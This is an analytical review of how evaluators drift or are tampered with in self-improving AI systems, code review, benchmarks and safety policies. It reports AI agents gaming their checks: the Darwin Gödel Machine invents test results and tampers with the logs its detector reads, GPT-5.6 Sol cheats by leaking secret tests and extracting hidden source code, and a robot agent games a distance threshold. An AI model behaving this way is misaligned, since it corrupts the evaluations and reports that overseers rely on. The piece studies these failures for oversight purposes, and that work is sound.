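The Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites its own code, sometimes wrote out the results of tests it had never run. In a side experiment reported in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) had the system try to fix this problem. A detection function searched each version's logs for invented tool use and gave a score of up to 2. Over 150 rounds of self-modification, the system produced one version that scored 1.67 and had partly fixed the problem. Another version scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications, but it had not solved the problem. One of its modifications had interfered with the records that the detector relied on, against explicit instructions.

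Anyone choosing by final score would have picked the wrong version. The developers found the problem in the code changes. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, a post by a company that helped build the system, attributes this to the archive, which keeps a traceable lineage of every change. This was tampering rather than evaluator drift, since the detector stayed the same. Rescoring the saved logs with the original detector would have given 2.0 again, because the fault was in the logs.

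The developers had hidden the detector's code from the agent while it modified itself. They report that such hacking was more frequent when the agent could see the code, but give no rates. Hiding an evaluator evidently reduces hacking but doesn't prevent it.

A complete run record contains each version's code change, parent version and results. An auditor can use this record, but not the final score alone, to find the edit that affected the scoring, check whether the score jumped at that point, and list the later versions that inherited the edit.

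### Where an edit acts and what it breaks

Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026), in *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, examined the published records of five systems in this way. They sort each finding by where in the loop the edit acts and by which obligation it breaks. An edit can act in five places:

- **Execution:** loading, configuring or running a version.
- **Evaluation:** turning the results into scores or judgments.
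- **Selection:** deciding which versions to keep or promote.
- **Recording:** storing versions, results and decisions.
- **Propagation:** passing versions, records or memory to later rounds.

It can break seven obligations:

| Obligation | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| Measurement validity | A measurement supports what people infer from it |
| Representational fidelity | A record matches the event, value or decision it stands for |
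| Procedural integrity | The edit follows the procedure that governs a computation or decision |
| Authorization and access | Actions stay within the permitted boundary |
| Protected artifacts and state | Protected files and other objects keep their required contents |
| Provenance | Each item points to the right version, run and source |
| Completeness | Every required item is present |

The Darwin Gödel Machine case would probably fall under recording, because the edit affected a log and left the scoring code alone.

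An auditor has to be able to assign both labels by comparing the system before and after the change. Neither label depends on the model's intent or on whether the edit helped the new version. This makes the labels easier to check but broader than one of the paper's definitions, which describes tampering as a change that raises measured performance without a real gain in capability.

### How well models spot planted tampering

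Changes in real runs have no labels showing which edits are sound, so Wang and colleagues planted edits in recorded changes from three systems and tested whether auditors could find them. The language model GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the edits in pairs, one tampered and one benign, for the same location and apparent purpose. The pairing prevents an auditor from succeeding just by recognising code that Sol wrote. People checked part of the dataset.

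In the first task, which had 1,765 evaluation examples, the auditor judged a segment of code that the researchers had pointed out. In the second, which had 1,801, it had to find any tampering in the whole change. The table shows five of the ten auditors.

| Auditor | Segments judged correctly | Tampered edits found | False-alarm rate on benign edits | Cost of the search task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
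| Claude Opus 5 | 90.4% | 84.2% | 9.4% | $168.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 89.6% | 74.9% | 6.3% | $7.90 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.6% | 86.7% | 9.3% | $244.00 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 56.0% | 24.8% | 0.2% | $14.70 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B, trained for the task | 53.5% | 83.4% | 81.2% | $3.50 |

The small Qwen model found nearly as many tampered edits as Opus 5, but only because it flagged almost everything. Wang and colleagues used Luna to audit the real runs because it was a reasonable compromise at about 3% of Sol's price. Luna could have had an advantage because it belongs to the same model family as Sol, which wrote the planted edits, although Opus 5, from a different developer, did about as well.

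Luna was worse at explaining tampered edits than at finding them. It named the right place in the loop for 40.2% of the tampered edits and the right obligation for 46.0%, counting edits it missed as failures. Among the edits it found, it named the right place roughly 54% of the time and the right obligation roughly 61%.

### What the auditor flagged in real runs

The five systems differ in how much of themselves they can change. ADAS uses a fixed agent to design new ones, while AFlow searches for better workflows. HyperAgents extends the Darwin Gödel Machine by making the part that proposes changes editable as well. ScientistOne, an automated research system, doesn't evolve its own harness, but its agents edit their task workspaces.

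The last column of the table, calculated from Luna's false-alarm rate, shows how many benign edits each change would need to contain for false alarms alone to produce the observed rate.

| System | Iterations with a finding | Findings per iteration | Benign edits needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
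| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

These rates are high, and Wang and colleagues conclude that tampering is widespread. But they counted everything Luna flagged without confirming each finding, and inspected only a sample of its output by hand.

### How far to trust the rates

Luna wrongly flagged 6.3% of the planted benign edits. If a change contains $n$ benign edits and nothing else, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

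$$1 - (1 - 0.063)^n.$$

For ten edits, this is 48%. Real changes often consist of many edits across several files, so the 15 or 20 in the table are plausible. The differences between systems may also partly reflect the size of their changes, since a system that rewrites more code each round gives the auditor more chances to be wrong.

A finding is therefore weak evidence that a large change contains tampering. If one edit in a ten-edit change were tampered with, Luna would flag something 86% of the time, compared with 48% for a clean change of the same size. If half of all such changes contained tampering, a finding would raise the probability that a given change did from 50% to only 64%. If all the Darwin Gödel Machine's changes had ten edits and at most one was tampered with, its 63% flag rate would mean that about 40% of the changes contained tampering.

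However, chance errors don't fit the results for ADAS and HyperAgents very well. If independent false alarms averaged 1.12 per iteration, about 31% of ADAS's iterations would have none, and more than that if the changes varied in size. Luna found nothing in only 15%. For HyperAgents, chance errors would leave about 38% of iterations with no findings, but Luna found nothing in only 26%. Findings this regular suggest that Luna was flagging something that recurs in most changes. That could be a real fault or an ordinary feature of the code that Luna wrongly flags every time. A programmer could probably tell which by reading twenty of the flagged changes.

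The 6.3% figure may be wrong for real code. The benign edits were in places where tampering could occur and had the same apparent purpose as tampered edits, so they may have been harder to clear than ordinary edits. But agents' own edits may be messier than planted ones. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, so it probably missed some in the real runs.

A correct finding does not necessarily mean that a score was inflated. A result filed under the wrong version breaks provenance whether it makes that version look better or worse, and the cause may be an ordinary bug. An agent that repairs a faulty test without permission breaks an access rule but improves the evaluator. The audit also did not measure whether any of the changes eroded an evaluator's standard.

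About 59% of the findings for HyperAgents concern evaluation, but the main experiments in *Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) kept the evaluation protocol and the rule for choosing parents fixed. An agent could change evaluation code in its own workspace without changing the score that determined which agents would have descendants. Some of these edits may still have misled the agent about its progress, which could harm later rounds.

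Luna's audit does not claim malice, so its findings are compatible with the original paper on the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which Zhang and colleagues report finding no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the generated agents. The audit also covers only each paper's primary runs, so it presumably leaves out the experiment on invented test results.

There is good evidence that the system really improved. The best agent from the search on SWE-bench, a set of real software issues, scored 28.9% on Polyglot, a coding benchmark that the search had not used, compared with 14.2% for the starting agent. An inflated SWE-bench score would not by itself have raised the Polyglot score. Tampering is therefore unlikely to explain most of the improvement, although some of the agent's edits may still have involved it.

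The breakdown by place in the loop is less reliable than the overall rates, since Luna often got the place wrong on planted edits. In the audit, recording accounted for a notable share of findings in the Darwin Gödel Machine (30%), while execution was the most common place in ADAS (42%) and ScientistOne (41%). The exact percentages mean little, but the differences are large enough to support Wang and colleagues' advice against checking only one part of the harness.

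### What later versions inherited

A faulty edit does little harm in an abandoned version, but it can distort every subsequent result if later versions inherit it. To trace inheritance, Wang and colleagues used the system's own criterion to identify the best agent at each iteration. They then followed its parent links back to the start and counted the findings introduced along the way that were still active.

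The final best agents in HyperAgents had 5.2 findings on average, and those in the Darwin Gödel Machine had 3.5. The averages were 1.0 for ScientistOne and 0.3 for AFlow, where several final agents had none. In HyperAgents and the Darwin Gödel Machine, findings from the first ten iterations were still present in the final agent after runs of 80 to 100 iterations. The published records for ADAS do not contain enough information to reconstruct its lineages.

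These numbers don't establish that selection rewarded tampering. The Darwin Gödel Machine averaged 1.18 findings per iteration, so three average changes would introduce about 3.5 findings. If the best agent had more than three ancestors, as seems likely, it carried no more findings than an arbitrary line of descent would have accumulated, and possibly fewer. The system also keeps every version that runs and can still edit code, whether or not its score rose, so an edit can survive simply because nothing removes it. False alarms persist too, since a harmless line that Luna flagged in round 5 still counts against the agent in round 80.

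A better test of selection would compare the rate of confirmed tampering in the winning lineages with the rate in branches that died out. If the rate were higher among the winners, and their scores rose when tampering appeared, that would be strong evidence that the loop was selecting for it.

Loops usually compare a new version with its parent, but the comparison won't reveal a fault the new version inherited. To find one, an auditor has to rerun the new version and a version from before the fault, both outside the agent's reach. Some designs try to prevent the problem instead. The Red Queen Gödel Machine lets its evaluators change but checks each replacement against fixed labels, and *Infinity Machine* (2026) rejects any change to the files of its kernel, the component that grades candidates.

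### How often published claims have an independent check

Few readers will go through a system's code changes, so most depend on the evaluation its developers report. In *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) examined 114 studies of self-improving systems to find out how often the studies report evidence for their claims. Of these studies, 90 describe their own system as recursively self-improving.

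A long list of accepted changes is poor evidence, as one of their proofs shows. Suppose a loop scores its starting system and $N$ proposed changes, none of which makes any real difference. The scores vary only through independent noise, and the loop accepts a change whenever it beats the current version. The $i$-th score is the highest so far with probability $1/i$, so the expected number of accepted changes is

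$$\sum_{i=2}^{N+1} \frac{1}{i}.$$

With 99 proposals, the loop accepts about four changes, and the reported score rises by about 2.5 standard deviations of the noise. If that standard deviation is two percentage points, the reported gain is five points, but a fair test on fresh tasks would show an average gain of zero.

Of the 90 studies, 90% report some evaluation beyond the tasks used during development, but only 60% test on tasks that played no part in choosing changes, checkpoints or settings. The 60% may be too high, because an AI assistant did most of the classification. In a random sample that a person classified independently, the figure was 45%. When the person and the assistant disagreed, a third reader sided with the person in 174 of 177 cases. The 45% is probably closer to the truth, though it is imprecise because the sample included only 22 of these studies.

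Fewer studies repeated the whole loop. Only 22% independently evaluated two or more complete runs (14% in the human-coded sample). A single successful run may have been luck, and Zhou's mixed results with Gemma show how much runs of the same loop can differ.

Fresh tasks also don't help much if the grader has the same weaknesses as the judge inside the loop. Chen and colleagues describe this with a bias $b$, which might be a preference for long or plausible answers, and a number $\lambda$ for how strongly the outside grader shares it. If the grader's other errors average out, the expected measured gain exceeds the expected true gain by

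$$\lambda \, \mathbb{E}[b(S_{\text{final}}) - b(S_{0})],$$

where $S_0$ is the starting system and $S_{\text{final}}$ is the final one. With $\lambda = 0$, the outside evaluation is fair. With $\lambda = 1$, it repeats the whole error of the judge inside the loop. Nobody can estimate $\lambda$ without some trustworthy reference, such as an executable check or expert labels. This is hardest for open-ended work. Of the 25 studies with open-ended or mixed tasks, one relied on human graders alone, four on model judges alone and fifteen on a mixture. The other five had no evaluation beyond the development tasks.

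In 14 of the 90 studies, the system changes its own evaluator, rubric or tests. Eight of these report no fixed external reference for the changes, so any rise in their scores is ambiguous. A fixed reference would only partly resolve this ambiguity, because it makes the evaluators comparable but not the outputs they grade.

Few papers would reveal such a problem if it occurred, because only 10 of the 90 report both scores from inside the loop and independent scores for the same rounds. Of all 114 studies, 24 report gains that carried over only partly, or not at all, to an independent evaluation. In one robotics project, the loop kept accepting changes that had passed replays, trials on fresh scenes and a held-out task, but the robot never succeeded at its target task in 123 rounds. The evaluator counted a reach as successful once the robot came within a certain distance, and the agent had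 learned to stop exactly at that distance.

The 24 studies can't establish a failure rate, because most of the other studies lack the paired scores needed to detect a failure. The census includes only studies found by searching for "recursive self-improvement" and close variants, so it misses similar work under other names. It also records only what papers report, and their authors may have done more.

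Chen and colleagues recommend that developers document changes to an evaluator as carefully as changes to the system. A paper should state what changed, why, and who authorised it, and give scores on a fixed reference from before and after the change.

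## Observations from code review, benchmarks and safety policies

Organisations also change their evaluators, and few publish the before-and-after scores that Chen, Zhu and Zheng recommend. In the cases below, people set the standards and no system rewrites itself, so these are not self-improvement loops. But the standards still came under pressure, including from full review queues, stalled scores and competitors.

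### Code review under a productivity target

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a goal of using AI to double the number of pull requests they merged each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues normally review before it is merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed 196,212 pull requests from 802 developers at the company between January 2024 and April 2026.

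The company reached its goal in the tenth month. By then it was producing 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer had roughly doubled. AI tools took over much of the reviewing.

| Share of pull requests with | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
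| Human approval without any comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated AI review | about 19% | about 84% |

The percentages understate the change because the total number of pull requests grew so much. If both sets of figures have roughly the same starting point, there were 310 later pull requests for every 100 early ones. On that scale, the number with no human review rose from 11 to about 99, and the number with a commented review also rose, from 39 to about 65.

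These numbers fit the model by You, Cao and Gurevych, in which reviewers can properly check only a fixed amount of work. The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. With 1.5 times the reviewers and 3.1 times the pull requests, a constant number of comments per reviewer would reduce the commented share from 39% to 19%, close to the 21% that He and colleagues observed. However, a comment is only a rough sign that somebody checked the code, and data from one company can't confirm the model.

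Most of this could happen without anyone deciding to lower the standard. Late in the period, however, the company changed the procedure and began sending pull requests through AI review and automatic approval. The queue for commented human reviews never returned to its earlier speed. The slowest tenth of those pull requests took at least 73 hours in 2026, compared with about 63 before the surge. The company therefore kept up by sending a smaller share of changes through that queue.

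Reviewers do not seem to have been especially lenient toward AI-written code. Pull requests labelled as AI-written were about as likely to get a human review as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer from the first human review to the merge. The decline in review affected both kinds of code, although by the end about 90% of pull requests had the AI label.

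### What merge and revert rates can show

The merge rate is this company's pass rate. He and colleagues call it essentially flat, although it drifted down from 91% to 85%. A standard can loosen even while the pass rate stays steady, as in the invented batch of 1,000 submissions. He and colleagues note that once review becomes lenient or automated, the gate itself has changed.

Reverts are better evidence because they happen after the merge. A revert is a pull request that undoes an earlier one, usually because something broke. If lax review had let in many more serious bugs, the share of reverts should have risen, but it fell slightly. He and colleagues also found that developers opened more bug fixes in the week after an AI-labelled pull request than after other pull requests. But the developers opened more new features too, and the two increases differed by only 0.3 percentage points. A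 sudden, large drop in quality therefore looks unlikely.

A slower decline could still have gone unnoticed. Let $u$ be the share of merged changes that are unsound, and $d$ the share of those that somebody discovers and reverts. The share of merged changes that somebody later reverts is then

$$r = u \cdot d.$$

The revert rate is 2% whether 10% of merged changes are unsound and developers revert a fifth of them, or 20% are unsound and developers revert a tenth. This matters here because fewer people were reading the code, which could raise the share of changes that are unsound ($u$) while lowering the share of those that developers revert ($d$).

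Rapid growth also makes the revert share look lower than it should. A revert today undoes a change from an earlier month, when there were fewer changes, but the share is calculated using today's larger total. Reverts per developer rose by a factor of 1.4, while pull requests per developer rose by a factor of 1.8.

Bug fixes per developer grew faster than either, by a factor of 2.6. AI tools may have let developers clear a backlog of old defects, or the new code may have needed more repairs. He and colleagues couldn't tell which, because they had no access to the company's issue tracker. They also lacked records of production incidents and a measure of how hard the code had become to maintain. They conclude that quality did not drop suddenly, but they do not rule out harm to quality.

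None of this shows evaluator drift in the strict sense, because nobody sent the same pull request through both the old and new review processes. Running a sample of old pull requests, some with known bugs, through both would measure the change directly.

### How typical is this company?

He and colleagues treat their productivity estimates as an upper bound because the company they chose was an unusually favorable site for AI adoption. It paid for AI tools without a spending limit and had many new code repositories. The decline in human review there may also be unusual.

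*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examines public code repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. About 80% of pull requests without traceable AI use had a formal review by a person other than the author, and this share held steady from early 2024. The rate for pull requests with traceable AI use was typically about eight percentage points lower. That gap disappears when the analysis weights by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific contributors account for most of it. Among a group the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. On this evidence, human review weakens most among the people who automate the most work, and a company-wide average could hide the decline.

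*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a survey by LeadDev, a software engineering publication, of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. In it, 47% said their organisations rely on AI coding agents to review code those agents wrote. Zhou's experiments suggest this could be a problem because a judge can share the writer's blind spots or anchor on the submitted answer. However, 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before it is merged, so agents often review code alongside people.

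CodeRabbit, which sponsored the survey, sells AI code review, so it has an interest in the finding that 45% of respondents consider review capacity their main bottleneck, and in any worry about coding agents checking their own work. The 82% figure is less convenient for the company, but it may be too high. People who approve code without commenting may count that as a manual review, and in the company that He and colleagues studied, such approvals outnumbered commented reviews by more than two to one at the end of the study period.

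Respondents were also more likely to check for AI reviewers' wrongful rejections than for their wrongful acceptances. In the survey, 74% said they always or usually have a person verify what an AI review tool flags, which catches only the first kind of error. Only 22% said their organisations track defects that reach production, so most would struggle to estimate how much unsound code their reviewers accept. Under these conditions, organisations could end up correcting only the wrongful rejections, though the survey did not ask whether anyone had loosened an AI reviewer in response to them.

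*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) asked 996 developers about their own use of AI in code review. Between 39% and 46% use it to draft review comments that a person then checks or edits, and between 13% and 23% let it write comments autonomously. These shares are compatible with LeadDev's higher figure of 47%, because LeadDev asked about whole organisations. The interviews in *Level Up!* suggest that a growing volume of pull requests may push developers toward AI review, which is consistent with the order of events at the company with the productivity target.

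### An index in which AI rates AI

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has begun to measure how much of its AI research and development Claude carries out, on a scale from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). At AL3, the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", meaning it can do most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above.

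Anthropic built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, and its own models made the ratings. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges both the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of standard methods.

The boundary between AL3 and AL4 is a matter of judgement, and in August at least 64% of the work was just below it. A slightly more generous rater that moved a tenth of this work up a level would add about six percentage points to the headline figure. Generosity alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26%, but it could distort smaller changes in future editions, especially if a newer Claude replaces the rater. One way to prevent this is to have the same rater score the records from both dates and have people rate a random sample.

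Anthropic also published figures on how it monitors its research agents. An automated monitor checks every action before it happens, and in August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions. A second system flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those reach a person. The low block rate could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor is lenient. To tell these explanations apart, Anthropic would need to plant known violations or have people examine a sample of unflagged transcripts, and the press accounts give no figures for either.

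### Auditing only the problems a model fails

Unlike code review, a benchmark has an answer key, which can be wrong. The Darwin Gödel Machine paper used a version of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues. A model reads an issue, edits the code without seeing the tests, and gets credit only if every test then passes. OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 candidate problems.

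By early 2026 progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. As OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains, the company wanted to know whether the remaining failures were the models' fault or the benchmark's. It selected 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts, and at least six software engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 59.4%:

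- In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests were too narrow. One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the problem description never mentions, so a correct solution that uses any other name fails.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide. One problem describes a single mathematical bug, but its tests also cover two other bugs that the same original change had fixed.
- The other 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

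These percentages apply to roughly the hardest quarter of the benchmark and amount to about 82 problems, or 16% of all 500. A model that solved every sound problem but never guessed a hidden requirement would score about 84%, only three points above the best score at the time.

The audit covered only problems that models failed, so it found tests that wrongly rejected correct fixes. Suppose that 20 other problems had tests so weak that a broken fix could pass. A model would tend to pass these, so they would be among the 362 problems that o3 passed reliably and OpenAI did not audit. Even careful engineers had little chance of finding a test that was too lenient. A team that repaired only the faults found by such an audit could raise scores by up to 16 points. Some of that rise would be deserved, but the benchmark would still give credit for broken code because the lenient tests would remain.

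OpenAI did examine successes in another way. It found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible, worth about six percentage points on the benchmark. In one of them, the model's reasoning named a parameter that the tests required but the problem description omitted, along with the software release that had introduced it. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2 and models from Anthropic and Google. All three could reproduce some of the original fixes or problem texts, evidently because they had been trained on them, so the 31 passes were weak evidence of ability.

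OpenAI stopped reporting results on the benchmark and recommended another, SWE-bench Pro. It could have relaxed the faulty tests instead, which would have raised its own scores. A stalled score prompted the audit, which is a reason to be suspicious of any revision that follows. But dropping the benchmark did not erode standards, because the faults are specific, anyone can check the published examples, and the finding about memorised answers counts against OpenAI's own results.

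OpenAI later audited the 731 public tasks in the replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and found serious faults in about 30% of them, according to a summary by the news site NeuronFeed. The faulty tasks OpenAI had found in SWE-bench Verified made up 16% of that benchmark, but the true share could be higher because most of its tasks were never audited. Changing evaluators removes known errors but can introduce others that nobody has looked for yet.

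### Repairing a benchmark breaks the trend

Developers can also repair a benchmark and keep using it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, did this with FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Its June 2026 page *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* describes an update that addressed errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. The hardest tier shrank from 50 problems to 43.

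This repair makes old and new scores hard to compare, because the published scores alone don't show how much of the difference comes from the model. A model that answered 20 of the original 50 problems correctly would have scored 40%. If it had failed all seven of the removed problems, it would score 46.5% on the remaining 43 without any improvement. Corrections to the answer key could then raise or lower its score.

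A large enough difference in scores can still be informative. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported that the best score at the tier's launch in July 2025 was about 5%, or two or three of the original problems. By September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the corrected set. If the hardest tier had errors at the same rate as the rest, about 21 of its 50 problems were faulty. Even if the launch model had answered all 21 correctly and been marked wrong each time, its score with a correct key would have been no more than about 48%. On that assumption, at least half of the rise is real, and probably nearly all of it.

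To compare two models whose scores differ by only a few points, Epoch AI or someone else would have to score both models' answers to the same 43 problems with the corrected key. Demand for such work is likely to grow, and Epoch AI announced its own benchmark auditing initiative in October 2026.

### One set of attempts, three scores

In the FrontierMath case, both the models and the test changed. An evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much a scoring rule can matter when the model, tasks and attempts stay the same. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model has a 50% chance of completing. It measures a task's length by how long the task takes a skilled person.

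METR (2026) tested Sol in June and detected a higher rate of cheating than for any public model it had evaluated with the same basic harness. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

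| How METR counts a detected cheating attempt | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As a failure (its standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Excluded from the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As a success | over 270 hours | None given |

The highest estimate is about 24 times the lowest. METR does not consider any of the three a robust measurement of Sol's capabilities, and the last is far beyond the range where it trusts its tasks.

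All three rules for scoring cheating have a defensible use. Counting it as failure makes sense for measuring how much honest work the model delivers, but it can underestimate ability, because the model might have been able to solve the task without cheating. Counting it as success rewards what the task forbids. Leaving out the cheating attempts is less neutral than it sounds, because it left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

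An evaluator could switch from the first rule to the third and report an enormous improvement in an unchanged model. METR guards against this by having a standard rule and publishing the alternatives beside it. Even under a fixed rule, the score depends on how much cheating METR detects. If a later model hid its cheating better, more of its forged successes would count as real, and its time horizon would rise. METR also thinks the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so small edits to either could also change the score.

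METR did this work under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI to approve the post. METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone in response to OpenAI's review, but warns readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

### Revising a commitment to pause

A safety policy is also an evaluator, because it determines whether a developer may continue with a model. Earlier editions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a pledge to pause development if the company lacked adequate safeguards. Version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite that took effect on February 24, 2026, dropped the pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that, under the new version, Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

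Under the new policy, Anthropic would no longer pause if it had a model without adequate safeguards and lacked a clear lead, as it would have under the old pledge. People made this revision, not a model choosing its own standard. It still counts as erosion by the definition used for other evaluators, because the new policy allows something the old pledge prohibited. That classification does not settle whether the loss is worth accepting.

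The best argument for the change is that a pause by one developer may not reduce the danger. If a careful company stops while less careful rivals continue, the rivals may end up with the most capable systems, leaving nobody safer. On this view, the old pledge was mistaken because it addressed the risk from Anthropic's own models but not the risk from other developers' models. Semafor's headline gives the purpose of the change as avoiding a slowdown in development, which is consistent with this argument but also with a commercial motive.

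However, the new condition removes the obligation to pause during a close race, when developers are most tempted to skip safeguards. If every leading developer adopted it, none would have to pause while they were level, even if all lacked adequate safeguards. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, titled its report on the change *The end of voluntary pauses*.

The disagreement is partly about what the pledge was for. If it was meant to keep Anthropic from building systems it couldn't make safe, the revision weakens it. If it was meant to reduce the total risk from AI, the effect of the revision depends on whether a pause would have influenced rivals or governments, and on how much worse the rivals' safeguards are. A reasonable person could change their mind given evidence on those points, but not given a count of how many models pass under each version.

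The new condition also allows the standard to drift without further edits to the policy. A competitor's release can shrink Anthropic's lead, so the same model with the same safeguards could require a pause one month and not the next. An outsider could not detect this change from a saved copy of the policy alone, and would also need a record of how large Anthropic thought its lead was at each decision.

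Version 3.0 depends heavily on the quality of risk reports, in which Anthropic assesses the dangers of its own models. In the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that the risk of its models automating research and development was very low, because Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the jobs of its entry-level researchers. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, most of Anthropic's autonomy tests had become saturated, meaning the models scored too high for the tests to rule out the danger. Anthropic relied partly on an internal staff survey instead.

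In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about overall risk because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. It also objected that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. One respondent had never directly answered whether Opus 4.6 had less than a 50% chance of soon being able to replace a junior researcher, and METR expected Anthropic to correct the report on this point.

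METR's criticism is of the argument and is not evidence that the models were dangerous. But it describes a common difficulty with replacing an evaluator. The old tests had to be replaced because they no longer distinguished safe models from dangerous ones. A survey of people who use the model every day can catch things a test misses, but its questions are easier to frame favorably and its answers are harder for outsiders to check.

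In November 2026, METR published an independent assessment of AI research at Anthropic, estimating that the pace of progress had about doubled. Globaia, a group that summarised the findings, notes that Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached conclusions on it. METR acknowledged that the public has to take more on trust than it would like.

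## Tests of frozen references for detecting a changed judge

Organisations that run school tests often need to compare results from different years, although the questions, students and markers all change. They use two kinds of frozen reference. Common items, which are questions that appear in both years' tests, help show whether lower scores come from harder questions or weaker students. Old answers rescored by the new markers can reveal whether marking has become stricter or more lenient, a change testers call rater drift.

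TIMSS, an international study of mathematics and science achievement in the fourth and eighth grades, uses both methods. Its 2023 assessment reused eight of the 14 blocks of questions in each subject and grade from 2019, according to TIMSS's *Achievement Scaling Implementation* (2024). Bookbinder, Tyack and colleagues (2024), in *Automated and Human Scoring in TIMSS*, explain that the marking guides for reused questions have to stay the same. Markers can still apply the same guide differently, so in 2023 each country's markers scored 200 of its 2019 answers to each reused question that needs human marking. TIMSS then compared these scores with the ones given in 2019. The old answers came up during the ordinary marking, and everyone who marked those questions had to take part.

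Drift can be small when trained people work under checks. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) summarises research on a multi-state testing programme from 2016 to 2018. The researchers measured leniency using answers that experts had already scored. Marking stayed fairly stable for mathematics and became slightly stricter for short English answers. For essays, it became slightly stricter on some traits and moderately more lenient on others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point, on scales that spanned 432 to 582 points.

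The researchers worked for Measurement Incorporated, which scores tests and so has an interest in this result. The small total may also reflect shifts in opposite directions that partly cancelled out. *The Effect of Year-to-Year Rater Variation on IRT Linking*, a study of methods for putting different years' tests on one scale, found that adjusting the writing scores for changes among markers altered how students' proficiency was classified. Students also can't rewrite the marking guide, whereas a self-improving system might.

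### Choosing which old answers to rescore

A rescoring check can mislead if the selection of old answers is lopsided. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) gives an extreme example in which every old answer has an even chance of getting 1 or 2 points when rescored, whatever it got the first time. The expected new average is therefore 1.5 for any selection. If 90 of 100 selected answers originally got 2 points and the rest got 1, the average falls from 1.9 to about 1.5 and the markers seem to have become stricter. If 80 of the 100 originally got 1 point and the rest got 2, the average rises from 1.2 to about 1.5 and the markers seem to have become more lenient, even though they score the same way in both cases.

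Judge models can cause the same illusion, because many give slightly different verdicts on the same work from one run to the next. If an unchanged judge reverses 10% of its verdicts on a second reading, it will fail about 10 of every 100 submissions it used to pass and pass about 10 of every 100 it used to fail. Anyone who rescored only the old failures would conclude the standard had slipped.

Donoghue and Sgammato's remedy requires a second set of scores from the original occasion. Analysts group the answers that first got the same score, compare their second scores from that occasion with their later scores, and combine the results across groups. In the simulations, this comparison detected drift reliably, while the usual before-and-after comparison did not. The same problem arises when a testing organisation replaces an automated scoring engine with an improved version. A team that plans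 to revise its judge should therefore run the original judge twice on the same work before changing anything.

### Separating the system's gain from the evaluator's

To find out how much of a rise in scores comes from the system, developers need to score the outputs of both the old and new systems with both the old and new evaluators. The pass rates in this table are invented.

| | Old evaluator | New evaluator |
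|---|---|---|
| Old system's outputs | 60% | 72% |
| New system's outputs | 65% | 78% |

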